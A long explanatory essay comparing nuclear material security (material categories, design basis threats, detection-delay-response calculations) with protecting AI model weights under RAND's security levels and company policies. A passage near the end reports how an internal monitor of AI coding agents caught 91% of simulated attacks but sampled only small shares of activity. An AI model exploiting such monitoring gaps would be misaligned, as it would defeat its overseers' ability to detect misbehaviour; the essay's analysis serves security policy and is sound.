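# Nuclear material security regimes as a model for protecting AI model weights

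## What the two regimes have to protect: nuclear material and model weights

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft and sabotage involving nuclear material. Over about fifty years, states have built a regime of treaties, international guidance, licensing rules, armed guards and careful measurement to do this. The strictest rules mainly cover separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU, uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235), because in practice a nuclear explosive needs one or the other.

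An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Until recently, only the companies that trained the models worried about guarding the weights. Some researchers now want governments to share the job, through an international regime if possible, and they use the security regime for nuclear material as an example.

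### Why thieves need the material more than the design

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and raising that share takes large banks of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a chemical plant has to separate it from intensely radioactive waste. Few states can do either on an industrial scale. A terrorist group almost certainly cannot, so it would have to steal or buy the material.

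Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think that a group without state backing probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon but might manage a crude device using information that is already public. The main bottleneck is therefore access to the material rather than bomb design, which is why security concentrates on guarding it.

A nuclear explosive can be made from a small amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" in its 2022 safeguards glossary as the approximate amount of material with which one cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which as metal would fill about 0.4 litres. For highly enriched uranium (HEU) it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount contained in about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment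 or 125 kg at 20%.

Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* that a bomb might require less material than these figures, which people often take for the minimum. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA's 8 kg is partly a planning number, since the agency sets the frequency of its inspections by the significant quantity. Halving theплutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, on a budget that Moore calls chronically short.

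The danger of losing nuclear material depends on its form as well as its amount. The IAEA estimates that a state with its factories ready and its other bomb components already built would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into finished weapon parts. It would take one to three weeks starting from oxides or similar compounds, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from uranium below 20% enrichment. A terrorist group would presumably be slower, but the order would stay the same, which makes metal the most dangerous form to lose.

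### What weights are and why anyone would steal them

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights through many layers, and predicts the next fragment of text. Developers start with more or less random weights and run an automatic procedure that gradually adjusts them, over trillions of words, to improve the model's predictions. When training stops, everything the model has learned is in its weights.

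The size of the file is the number of weights (also called parameters) times the storage each one takes. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Storing each parameter less precisely shrinks the file. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's published description of its Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or roughly four and a half bits per parameter.

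*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, argues for guarding the weights in particular. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting the research behind them. A thief who copies the weights avoids these expenses and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers connect. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can also remove the restrictions that the developer trained into the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that someone could then distribute the altered model at scale.

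RAND also focuses on weights because they are more practical to protect. Very few people need to read out the full weights, while many engineers have to know the architecture and much of the training data comes from public sources. Stealing the weights would also mean transferring terabytes, which is easier to notice than a leaked document.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one and arguably two leading models whose weights leaked irreversibly, Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. These leaks are consistent with the report's finding because both developers had already given the file to outsiders, so nobody had to break in. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have occurred, since copying a file leaves the original in place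 and a company may not notice.

AI looks much like the nuclear case, in that a defender can lock up one bulky item but not the know-how that goes with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with the techniques behind them, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. But know-how helps a rival more in AI than in the nuclear case, so locking up weights hinders a rival less than locking up plutonium does. A bomb design doesn't produce plutonium, whereas better algorithms make a comparable model cheaper to train. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

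### Security, safeguards, safety and arms control

People who discuss "an IAEA for AI" tend to conflate several kinds of nuclear rules that address different threats. Suppose 8 kg of plutonium goes missing from a reprocessing plant. If a technician smuggled it out, nuclear security has failed. If the government took it for a secret weapons programme, the plant's guards may have helped. Detecting this is the purpose of safeguards, the IAEA's checks that a state is not diverting material to weapons. If the plutonium leaked through a cracked pipe, the failure is in nuclear safety, which deals with accidents. Arms control, by contrast, limits the weapons that states openly possess, as the START treaties did for American and Soviet (later Russian) strategic arsenals.

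In its nuclear safety and security glossary, the IAEA distinguishes security from safeguards. Nuclear security covers criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, while protecting material for reasons of non-proliferation falls outside the agency's security guidance. The agency's powers also differ between the two. Its safeguards inspectors enter plants under legal agreements with the state. For security, it writes recommendations and sends advisers when a state invites them, and the guards work for the state or the operator.

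The main parts of the security regime are these:

| Instrument | Date | Binding? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection | 1975, latest revision 2011 | No, unless a state adopts it in law or by agreement | Sorts material into three categories and recommends protection for each |
| Physical protection convention (CPPNM) | 1980 | Yes, for its parties | Requires protection of material in international transport and makes theft a crime |
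| Cooperative Threat Reduction | 1991 | Through agreements with recipient states | US money to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons and materials |
| IAEA advisory missions (IPPAS) | 1995 | No | Foreign experts review a state's protection at its request |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Yes, for all UN members | Requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials from non-state groups |
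| Amendment to the CPPNM | 2005, in force 2016 | Yes, for states that join it | Extends the convention to domestic use, storage and transport, and to sabotage of facilities |
| Nuclear terrorism convention (ICSANT) | 2005 | Yes, for its parties | Makes acts of nuclear terrorism crimes and provides for prosecution or extradition |
| Nuclear Security Summits | 2010–2016 | No | Leaders' pledges to remove or better protect material |

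Nothing in the table gives an international body the right to inspect a country's guards and fences without being invited. Proposals for "an IAEA for AI" with intrusive inspectors therefore borrow from safeguards rather than from physical security rules.

Preventing theft and verifying compliance with agreements may be harder to separate for model weights than for nuclear material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how states could check one another's promises about running powerful models. An inspector would have to watch every running copy, which is feasible only if the weights stay in a few known data centres. The paper therefore treats strong security that another party can verify as a precondition of such a deal. A stolen copy could be run at a site unknown to inspectors, the equivalent of an undeclared nuclear facility.

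### Who compares weights to fissile material, and why

In *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Arguello calls weights the "fissile core" of AI and argues that a developer who publishes them gives working capability to everyone, including hostile groups, with no way to switch it off afterwards. This argument is about open release more than theft.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons more often treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept this part of the analogy, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, an advanced model needs advanced chips, and few actors control either. Neither mapping is exact. Chips produce weights and can be reused to produce more, much as centrifuges produce enriched uranium, so on that reading weights correspond to the HEU. But HEU must still be made into a bomb, which the IAEA estimates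 takes weeks or months, whereas weights are a finished product that a thief with chips can run without a comparable delay.

Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities. A country can run power reactors without ever enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can watch for enrichment to that level, but the same AI model that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Ownership also differs, since companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is less "excludable" than nuclear technology, meaning it is harder to keep people from getting it, because nothing in AI is as scarce as plutonium or enriched uranium.

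Whether these objections defeat the analogy depends on how it is used. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. They fall into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The review's main finding is that much of this work does not depend on the two technologies being alike.

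Some authors borrow concepts from nuclear history, while others look for mistakes to avoid. Stafford and colleagues combined theories of nuclear arms races and patent races, and found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not find a scheme fair if it locks in one country's lead. In 1946 the United States offered in the Baruch Plan to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The same objection could apply to weights, since a regime that protects the best models also protects whoever has them. Ord draws a different warning from the 1940s, when Soviet spies got the key ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its security. The spies took information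 that the Americans still had afterwards, which makes the case a closer precedent for copied weights than any theft of plutonium.

The remaining use of the nuclear comparison is to widen the range of policies people will discuss. Officials in the 1940s seriously considered international ownership of the most dangerous nuclear activities, so an AI proposal on that scale at least has a precedent.

Hatz makes a fair but limited case. Vocabulary, warnings and precedents for boldness do not show that any given nuclear rule would work for model weights, and Hatz does not claim that they do. The sample is also skewed, because the review included only works that were written to draw lessons from the nuclear domain and that ended in recommendations.

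Writing on nuclear models for AI governance pays little attention to protection against theft. Proposals about non-proliferation treat weight security as one measure among several, while a whole literature, much of it critical, discusses the IAEA as a model. Critics point to the agency's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the role of private firms and the lack of any shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. Several of these objections apply most strongly to safeguards, where the inspected party may want to cheat. A company that owns valuable weights, by contrast, does not want to lose them, but it may spend too little on guarding them, a problem with which the nuclear security regime has long experience.

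### What rules on weights exist already

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no treaty on weight security comparable to the physical protection convention, though there are softer texts. The G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, from October 2023, lists model weights among the things to secure. The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which Government.nl published as a diplomatic statement on 10 November 2026, affirms a common responsibility for safe and secure AI. The same month, the United States and partner governments signed the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains, which sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance,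 a forum for all 193 UN members, first met in Geneva in July.

Binding duties come from domestic and European law. In all EU member states, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that an Illinois law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require large developers to adopt safeguards against the theft of weights. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the federal government to go further and treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility, though so far it has been largely a business decision.

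## How much protection: material categories, defined threats and security levels

A law that requires "adequate" cybersecurity doesn't specify how much protection is enough, or against whom. Nuclear regulators specify both, using a table that sorts material into categories by type and quantity, and a written description of the likely attackers a site must be able to stop. For model weights, RAND's 2024 report describes attackers and lists protections to match, but there is not yet an agreed table for sorting weights into categories.

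### Sorting material by type and weight

The physical protection convention and INFCIRC/225 both follow a "graded approach", in which protection rises with the material's appeal to a thief and the harm its loss could do. They use nearly the same table of material categories. The version below comes from *Appendix M to Part 110*, in the export rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took it from the fifth and latest revision of INFCIRC/225.

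| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium of 10% to under 20% | None | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium above natural but under 10% | None | None | At least 10 kg |

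The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so 5 kg means 25 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment or about 5.6 kg at 90%. Category I starts at a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth of that for HEU. This margin is sensible if a thief might make several trips or steal from several sites.

Mixed stocks need their own rule, because a plant could otherwise stay just under the limit for each material. The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* counts the most sensitive materials "in any combination". The NRC's formula adds the grams of uranium-235 in HEU to 2.5 times the combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233 (another isotope that works in a bomb), and Category I begins at 5,000. A plant with 1.5 kg of plutonium and 2 kg of uranium-235 in HEU would be in Category II for each material alone, but its combined total is 5,750, which puts it in Category I.

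Radiation can lower the category of fuel because it makes the fuel hard to steal. INFCIRC/225 treats material as irradiated if it gives off more than 1 gray per hour at one metre without shielding. A dose of around 4 grays kills about half of those who receive it without treatment, so anyone carrying the fuel by hand could soon receive a fatal dose. Fuel that belonged in Category I or II when fresh may drop one category while its dose rate stays above 1 gray per hour at one metre.

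Irradiation raises the category of ordinary power-reactor fuel. The fuel is at most Category III when fresh, but plutonium builds up inside it in the reactor, and the IAEA table puts it in Category II once irradiated. The plutonium would rank higher still if someone separated it. Under the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2006), irradiated fuel is Category II if it contains more than 500 g of plutonium and Category III if it contains between 15 and 500 g, and no amount makes it Category I. The radiation that helps protect spent fuel fades over decades, so the fuel can eventually need stronger guarding than it did when it left the reactor.

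Each category has a minimum standard of protection. The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* reproduces the convention's requirements for material in storage during international transport. Category III material must be in an area with controlled access. For Category II, guards or electronic devices must monitor the area constantly, and a physical barrier with few entrances must surround it. Category I also requires guards in close contact with a response force and trustworthiness checks on everyone who enters. Before material is moved, the sender, carrier and receiver must agree when and where responsibility changes hands, and Category I shipments also need escorts. For material inside a country, INFCIRC/225 recommends nested zones. A protected area is enough for Category II, but Category I material should be in an inner area within it.

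The table is crude in places. A kilogram of plutonium counts the same whether it is a lump of metal or dispersed through tonnes of scrap. *Should INFCIRC/225/Rev.3 Categorization of Nuclear Material Be Revised* observes that the table had changed little since the IAEA's first guidance in 1972 and argues for revising it to deal better with materials that contain plutonium. The US Department of Energy grades its own stocks more finely. Plutonium metal reaches Category I at 2 kg, but oxide only at 6 kg, since a thief would still have to process the oxide. Even the cruder table has a great practical advantage, because the operator and the inspector can both measure the material and get roughly the same answer.

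### The attackers a site must be able to stop

The protection a facility needs also depends on who might attack it, so a state needs a design basis threat, which describes the attackers its operators should plan for. INFCIRC/225 recommends one for Category I material and for facilities where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. Intelligence agencies and police assess who might attack. A government authority, often the nuclear regulator, then selects the attackers operators must be able to defeat and specifies their numbers, training, weapons, vehicles and possible help from insiders.

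The public part of the American version, 10 CFR 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and can split into teams that enter at several points. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and an insider's help, and they may launch cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the more specific details secret because attackers could use them to work out how many people they would need.

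Deciding which attackers an operator must defend against also divides responsibility between the operator and the state. The NRC considers what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. When it revised the rule in 2007, it declined to require operators to defend against attack from the air. It left that to the armed forces and aviation security, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

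Under an older rule, 10 CFR 50.13, applicants for a reactor licence need not protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from 1967, when an opponent of the Turkey Point reactors in Florida argued that the plant should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The rationale was that defending the country was the government's job, and that a utility could not realistically buy its own air defences.

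An AI company could make the same argument about Chinese or Russian intelligence, but 10 CFR 50.13 is a weaker precedent than it looks. The rule deals with attack and sabotage, not quiet theft, and it assumes that someone else is doing the defending. A government that sent commandos into an American nuclear plant would risk war with the United States, whereas intelligence services routinely copy files over networks with little risk of retaliation. If AI companies had a similar exemption, no army would be there to stop the attackers they were excused from defending against.

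### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND started with the possible attacks. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people at leading AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights. These range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to tampering with suppliers' software, eavesdropping on a computer's electromagnetic emissions and taking over the site by military force. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 in the real world.

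The researchers also defined five classes of attacker by resources and skill. For each class, experts estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation using each vector was to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. The scheme introduces protection against a vector at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals might overlook them.

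The result is five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Every level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
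| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders | Access only through software that resists copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, suppliers limited to in-house or extremely reliable ones, eight independent layers |

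At SL3, the company assumes that the attacker already has something it doesn't expect, such as an employee's login or an unreported software flaw. It therefore reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, and checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

At SL4 the company has to build its critical protections into hardware rather than rely on software, because states know of many undisclosed software flaws at once. This may mean changing how it sets up data centres. It would also adopt confidential computing, which isolates the weights from the rest of the machine even while a chip is using them. Its security team needs people who have dealt with intelligence agencies, and enough authority to resist pressure from the rest of the company.

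SL5 requires the protection the US government gives its compartmented top-secret information. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and even authorised staff must be unable to carry much data out of the room. If a production system breaks, engineers may not plug in an outside device to fix it. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The missing technology includes tamper-resistant devices designed to run AI models, though RAND left out anything that depended on novel research.

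Each security level combines a design basis threat with the protections needed to meet it, but RAND has no authority to impose either. RAND also had to rely on public evidence and interviews where a government would use secret intelligence, which matters most at the highest levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to reduce the number of people with access to the low tens, and whether limits on output would protect the weights or just hamper legitimate use.

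Attackers are changing too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes AI helping attackers to work faster and across more targets with fewer resources. RAND's classes still work, because a gang that gains the abilities of a state agency moves up a class. But a company could keep every SL3 measure in place and gradually stop being safe from criminals. A state can revise a design basis threat as its intelligence changes, and any official version of RAND's scale would also need revising, probably more often.

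Both schemes largely omit the home government as an attacker. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state, and warns that companies will have a much harder time where the local intelligence services use state power at home. The government that writes a design basis threat is unlikely to list itself. Nuclear safeguards partly fill this gap by monitoring the state.

### What should put a model in a category?

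RAND's security levels describe how to stop a given attacker, but RAND doesn't prescribe which models need which level. Nuclear rules use material categories to decide how much protection each material needs. A regulator would have to assign models to levels on some measurable basis, and the main candidates are the computing power used in training and the dangerous abilities found in tests.

The amount of computation used to train a model is the closest equivalent to the mass of nuclear material in kilograms. A company can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it against the chips and electricity used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the top class once its training has taken more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities.

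The relation between computing power and danger keeps changing, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and decades-old designs. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer will need only 1/64 as much after four years. A threshold that covered a dangerous model in the first year would then miss an equally dangerous one in the fifth. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, acknowledges this problem in its proposed framework for regulating advanced AI, which suggests that adding a capability threshold may make sense as training costs fall.

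People fear models for their capabilities, which Anthropic already uses to set its own security targets. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a voluntary framework, comes closer to a category table for weights than RAND's report does. For a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For one that could help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It recommends about the same security for a model that could take over the work of the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

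That last recommendation looks too low on RAND's own scale. The policy aims to stop users backed by top-tier states from causing catastrophe with stolen weights. But SL4 covers only those states' standard operations, and a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top-priority target, which calls for SL5. Anthropic's requirement could change, since it would be based on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible international safety regime. States inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats.

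Testing a model is also much less reliable than weighing nuclear material. Anthropic (2026) reported in February, in its log of policy changes, that it was becoming hard to rule out confidently that a model had reached its research-automation threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also admitted that some of its earlier tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. A thief would have no reason to leave those techniques out. The company that runs the tests also has to pay for the security if the result is high, so it has an incentive to get a low one. The operator of a plutonium plant has the same incentive, but an inspector can check the operator's figures by weighing the plutonium.

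It is probably best to use both. Computing power, or spending on training, could set a provisional category before training begins, since the weights may be worth stealing before anyone has finished testing them. Test results could then raise or lower the category, but the model would keep the higher one if they were inconclusive. Anthropic applied a similar default in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model needed it. RAND also suggests that strong measures might apply by default to unassessed models that look risky.

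Even with a good measure, weights would differ from nuclear material in some ways. An operator with 3 kg of plutonium can bring it down to Category II by keeping 1.5 kg at each of two sites, but copying weights to a second data centre creates another site that needs full protection. Blending HEU down to low enrichment also lowers its category, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model that a company still wants to use. Spent fuel gets easier to steal as its radiation fades, while a model usually becomes less worth stealing as others catch up, and its weights no longer need guarding once the developer has published them. A category for weights would therefore need an expiry date, or at least a regular comparison with what anyone can download.

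### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. The rating applies to the companies, not to particular models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*), so a company might protect its most sensitive model better than its overall rating suggests.

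Anthropic disputes the newspaper's description of the assessments because RAND carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable when applied to the details, since an outsider can't easily count the employees who can reach the weights or tell whether two layers of security are really independent. Details like these determine whether a company meets SL3 or falls just short. But it is a weak objection to the larger finding that neither company can reliably keep out a capable state, because Anthropic has conceded that it can't.

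Anthropic acknowledges the limits of its weight security in an appendix to its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of protecting against those attackers. It expects the problem to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers of uneven security, and because theft becomes more attractive as a company restricts legitimate access to its models. The report lists ten security controls but redacts the caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell how well those six work.

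ASL-3 and SL3 differ on insiders. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insider threats in general. Anthropic's ASL-3 originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which fits the newspaper's rating of "at or just below". The evidence for OpenAI's rating is thinner and comes mainly from the Financial Times' sources and Rosen.

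Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company's security team concluded that exposure was growing faster than defences, partly because its Mythos model was now capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features and, among other changes, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. The August report came after these measures and still put state attackers out of scope. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that this isn't good enough for a company with an unreleased model whose theft would be "extremely bad".

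Competition is part of the explanation. Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and SL4 appears only among the recommendations for the industry. The company argues that a developer that stopped to put strong protections in place could fall behind less careful ones. Nuclear operators don't face this problem in the same form, because a government defines the threat that all its licensees must protect against. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wants something similar for AI. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that she thinks the labs could do much more and should be required to.

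### Whether anyone can keep out a superpower

A requirement is only useful if companies can meet it, and there is serious disagreement about whether they could ever meet SL5. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers it implausible that security could keep out a superpower. It proposes protecting weights mainly from terrorists and other rogue actors, and using the threat of sabotage by other states to deter rival states from seeking dominance through AI.

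Plenty of evidence supports their view. RAND cites breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. In 2020 the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, and an FBI director has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A state that has already paid for its tools can use them against another target at little extra cost. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. AI companies, unlike holders of plutonium, also have to connect what they are protecting to the internet in order to sell it.

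RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, so the case for SL5 doesn't depend on making a system impenetrable. Past breaches are also an imperfect guide to whether model weights can be protected. Attackers got malicious code into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz even though its control network had no internet connection, but they only had to get a small program in, whereas stealing a frontier model means getting terabytes out. Even partial protection would help if it forced a rival to spend years on an operation or to rely on a recruited employee who might get caught.

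So the two positions are less opposed than they first appear. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues persuasively that a country shouldn't rest its safety on a rival never getting the weights. It is less persuasive as a reason to stop at SL3, because many attackers fall between a criminal gang and a superpower's top-priority operation, and SL4 is meant to stop most of them. Smaller states run capable intelligence agencies, and large states have more targets than they can treat as top priorities. The threat of sabotage would do little to deter any of these attackers, especially if the victim didn't notice the theft.

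The stronger objection to SL5 may be the burden it would impose. According to Mehta, Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow their research. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. This would bring the protection of weights closer to that of nuclear weapons themselves, which states do not leave to a licensed company with a private guard force.

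A company that waits for a test to show that its model needs SL4 or SL5 will have to guard that model for years with whatever security it has already built. RAND expects some of the higher-level measures to take years, and advises companies in a hurry to start on those while they are still working through the lower levels. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" security research projects, which explore unconventional ways to defend against the best-resourced attackers.

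## Stopping thieves and insiders: detection, delay, response and two-person control

A nuclear site stops a thief by noticing the break-in, slowing the thief down and getting enough guards to the spot in time. Security engineers treat these three steps as one calculation. Much of it also applies to a company guarding model weights, where a slow network connection delays a thief as a thick wall would. In both fields, the calculation works less well against insiders because they don't have to break in.

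### Why an alarm has to come early

Suppose a thief needs one minute to cut through the outer fence, one to cross the yard, three to break into the building, five to open the vault and two to get away. The guards need six minutes from the alarm to arrive in force. If a sensor goes off as the thief gets through the fence, 11 minutes of work remain and the guards arrive with five minutes to spare. If the first alarm comes when the building door gives way, seven minutes remain and the guards arrive with one to spare. If it comes when the vault opens, only two remain, and the guards get there four minutes after the thief has left.

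Under this principle, which engineers call timely detection, an alarm helps only if the remaining delay exceeds the response time. The critical detection point is the last place on the route where this is still true, which in this example is the building door. A stronger vault door would give the guards more time, but a second fence outside the first sensor would add almost nothing, because the guards would not yet have been alerted when the thief cut through it.

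Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the usual way of putting numbers on this. The probability of interruption, P_I, is the chance that enough guards arrive before the thief finishes. The probability of neutralisation, P_N, is the chance that the guards then stop the thief. The effectiveness of the whole system is the product of the two:

P_E = P_I × P_N

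Suppose a site has one sensor, placed early enough for the guards to arrive in time. The chance that it detects the thief and someone confirms the alarm is 0.9, and the chance that the message then reaches the guards is 0.95. P_I is therefore 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. If the guards win 80% of such encounters, P_E is 0.855 × 0.8, or about 0.68. Nearly one attack in three succeeds, even though each part of the system works at least 80% of the time.

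The formula also shows where to spend money. Raising detection to 0.99 raises P_E to 0.75, while guards who win 95% of the time raise it to 0.81. Adding a second, independent sensor that works only half the time raises the chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.95, because a thief goes undetected only if both sensors fail (1 − 0.1 × 0.5). But if the guards always arrive a minute too late, P_I is zero, and P_E stays at zero despite any of these improvements.

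Sites get their figures by timing how long it takes to cut through doors, trying to sneak past sensors and staging mock attacks. Each P_E applies to one route and one kind of attacker, usually taken from the design basis threat. A clever attacker will look for the weakest route, so that route's P_E matters most. The figures assume that the equipment works and that people take alarms seriously.

On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building that holds the main American store of highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans, hung banners and hammered on the wall. The sensors had detected them, but the Department of Energy's inspector general found that a camera that would have shown them had been broken for about six months, and that the guards were used to false alarms. Guards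 who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance work.

The activists were not close to stealing uranium, because they still had to get into the building. But a better-equipped group would have had the same amount of time before guards responded. Y-12 had paid for fences, sensors and an armed force, but lost most of their value at the step between detection and response, when a person has to decide whether an alarm is real.

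AI companies also have to sort real alarms from false ones, and they get more alarms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes an AI supervisor that monitors the company's internal coding agents. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model filtered out common false positives, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. The supervisor looks for misbehaving AI agents rather than thieves, but the sorting is much the same.

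The supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one test, but for most employees the company promised only to run it on at least 10% of code edits and commands. A monitor that catches 91% of the attacks it checks may still miss most attacks if it checks only a small share of activity. Coverage had grown by August, when about half the text from common coding agents reached the more thorough of two monitors at some point, ai.rud.is reports. The sampling rate for some other internal traffic was 0.2%.

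### Slowing down the file

An egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights, is the closest equivalent to a vault door. The time a thief needs is the file size divided by the connection speed. Copying out 2 terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second.

| File | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
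|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights at two bytes each (2 TB) | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 23 days |
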